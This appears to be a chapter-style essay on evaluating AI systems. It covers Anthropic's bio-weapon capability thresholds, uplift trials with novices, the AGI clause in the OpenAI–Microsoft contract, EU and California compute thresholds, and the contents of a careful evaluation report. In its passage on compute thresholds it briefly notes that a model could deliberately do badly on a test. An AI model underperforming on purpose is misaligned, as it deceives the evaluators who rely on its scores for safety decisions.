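A ranking is of little use to evaluators who need to know whether a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic has two thresholds for help with chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one.

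A laboratory can't test for the harm itself, so it usually reasons through a substitute:

1. It describes the harm and identifies an ability that a model would need in order to cause it.
2. It tests for that ability, with strong elicitation.
3. If the model falls well short, the laboratory concludes that it is below the threshold.

A model that fails a test of an ability needed for a larger capability can be assumed to lack that capability, unless better elicitation would have revealed the ability. A model that passes has one of the abilities it would need, but may lack others. The laboratory then has to consult specialists and weigh other evidence, so the final decision depends on judgement rather than on the score alone.

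Laboratories can at least decide in advance what to do when they are unsure. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it hadn't established that it did. This is like having a test that can return "too close to call" and treating that result as dangerous. Some models will get safeguards they don't need, but fewer models that need them will go without.

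The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. A test can measure the current model accurately and still give no warning about the next one. Suppose a model is 10 points below a danger threshold and each new model has usually gained about 5. The laboratory might expect the next release to be safe, but a gain of 15 would put it past the threshold. The laboratory could still discover this by testing the new model before release, but by then the model would already exist, and strong enough safeguards might not be ready.

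Bogaart and colleagues point out that Fable 5.2's score of 174 on the Epoch index was above the earlier trend for reasoning models. They also stress that this is only one data point, and a jump in a general index needn't mean an equal jump in biology.

A more direct approach is to measure what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025. The share of people who completed a core set of tasks did not differ significantly, at about 5.2% with the models and 6.6% without them.

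This study is better evidence about practical help than a written biology exam, because participants had to physically do the work, but it isn't strong evidence that the models gave no help. Only nine people completed the core tasks, and an approximate 95% confidence interval for the models' effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The group with models also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6% to 12%.

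Trials like this are also slow. The participants did their work in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared the following February. The results don't show what Mythos 5.2 could help a novice do, or what any model could help an expert do. A laboratory that must decide about a new model within weeks will usually have to rely on quicker tests, and can use occasional trials to check whether those tests predict anything.

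### AGI in a contract and computation in law

For several years, large sums of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Its early agreement with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

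Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor proxy. A narrow system that dominated a rich market could meet a profit-based definition of general intelligence, while a generally intelligent system that its developer gave away would not. The definition may still have suited the contract, which was about dividing money.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI had a financial interest in the decision because it would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The panel took that decision away from OpenAI, but the companies didn't say in the announcement which tests it would use. Experts who disagreed about the meaning of AGI could have voted differently on the same evidence.

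The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's revenue payments now continue until 2030, subject to a cap, regardless of its technical progress. When Greg Brockman said in September that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, the payments no longer depended on whether he was right. The companies had replaced a capability threshold with a date, which is less related to what they originally cared about but much harder to dispute.

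Lawmakers face a similar problem when they want stricter rules for the most capable models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps such as addition and multiplication). The model's developer then has extra duties, including testing the model and reducing serious risks.

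For a typical language model, a common estimate of training computation is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the internal values that training adjusts. Training a model with 100 billion of them on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the limit. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take about 1.02 × 10^25 and the presumption would apply, although the extra two trillion tokens would probably make little difference to what the model could do.

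Training computation has advantages as a legal proxy for capability. A developer can estimate it before training begins, the result doesn't depend on elicitation, and a model can't lower it by deliberately doing badly on a test. But better training methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of computation. The count also leaves out the resources a model uses after training, which can greatly affect its performance. And a developer can try to avoid the extra duties by staying just below the threshold.

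The AI Act allows for some of these errors. A developer can argue that a model above the limit doesn't pose the risks the law is concerned with, and the European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below it. Officials can therefore use the count as a first filter and correct its results with other evidence. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act sets a limit ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. Neither figure marks a known boundary in capability, so lawmakers may need to adjust them as training methods change.

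### What a careful report states

Jo and Wilson's Evaluation Card would record what a score is supposed to mean. Readers also need to know how evaluators obtained it and whether it applies to their own decision. A careful report therefore states:

- Tasks: where they came from, what they leave out, and whether the system could have seen them before. It also lists any tasks the evaluators removed, and why.
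- Weights: how much each task counts and how the evaluators combined the results. If they publish the result for each task, readers can apply different weights.
- Resource budget: the limits on tokens, time, attempts and tools, and the cost of a typical run. Any comparison with another system should use the same limits or explain the difference.
- Elicitation: the scaffold and prompts, how much effort went into improving them, and whether performance was still rising when the evaluators stopped.
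- Uncertainty: the margin of error, the number of independent tasks behind it, and any problems that the margin doesn't include, such as a biased grader.
- Intended use: the decision that the score can support, and the obvious ones that it can't.

A report on Hazel, for example, might state that it correctly translated 81% of 400 contracts drawn at random from one agency's work in the past year. Every contract counted equally. Hazel had one attempt at each, with a dictionary and a limit of 50,000 tokens, and the evaluators chose its prompt after trying five on a separate set of contracts. Two lawyers marked each translation without knowing who or what had produced it. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points. The result could justify having Hazel write first drafts for a translator to correct, but not sending its translations to clients unchecked, since about one in five would contain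 a mistake.
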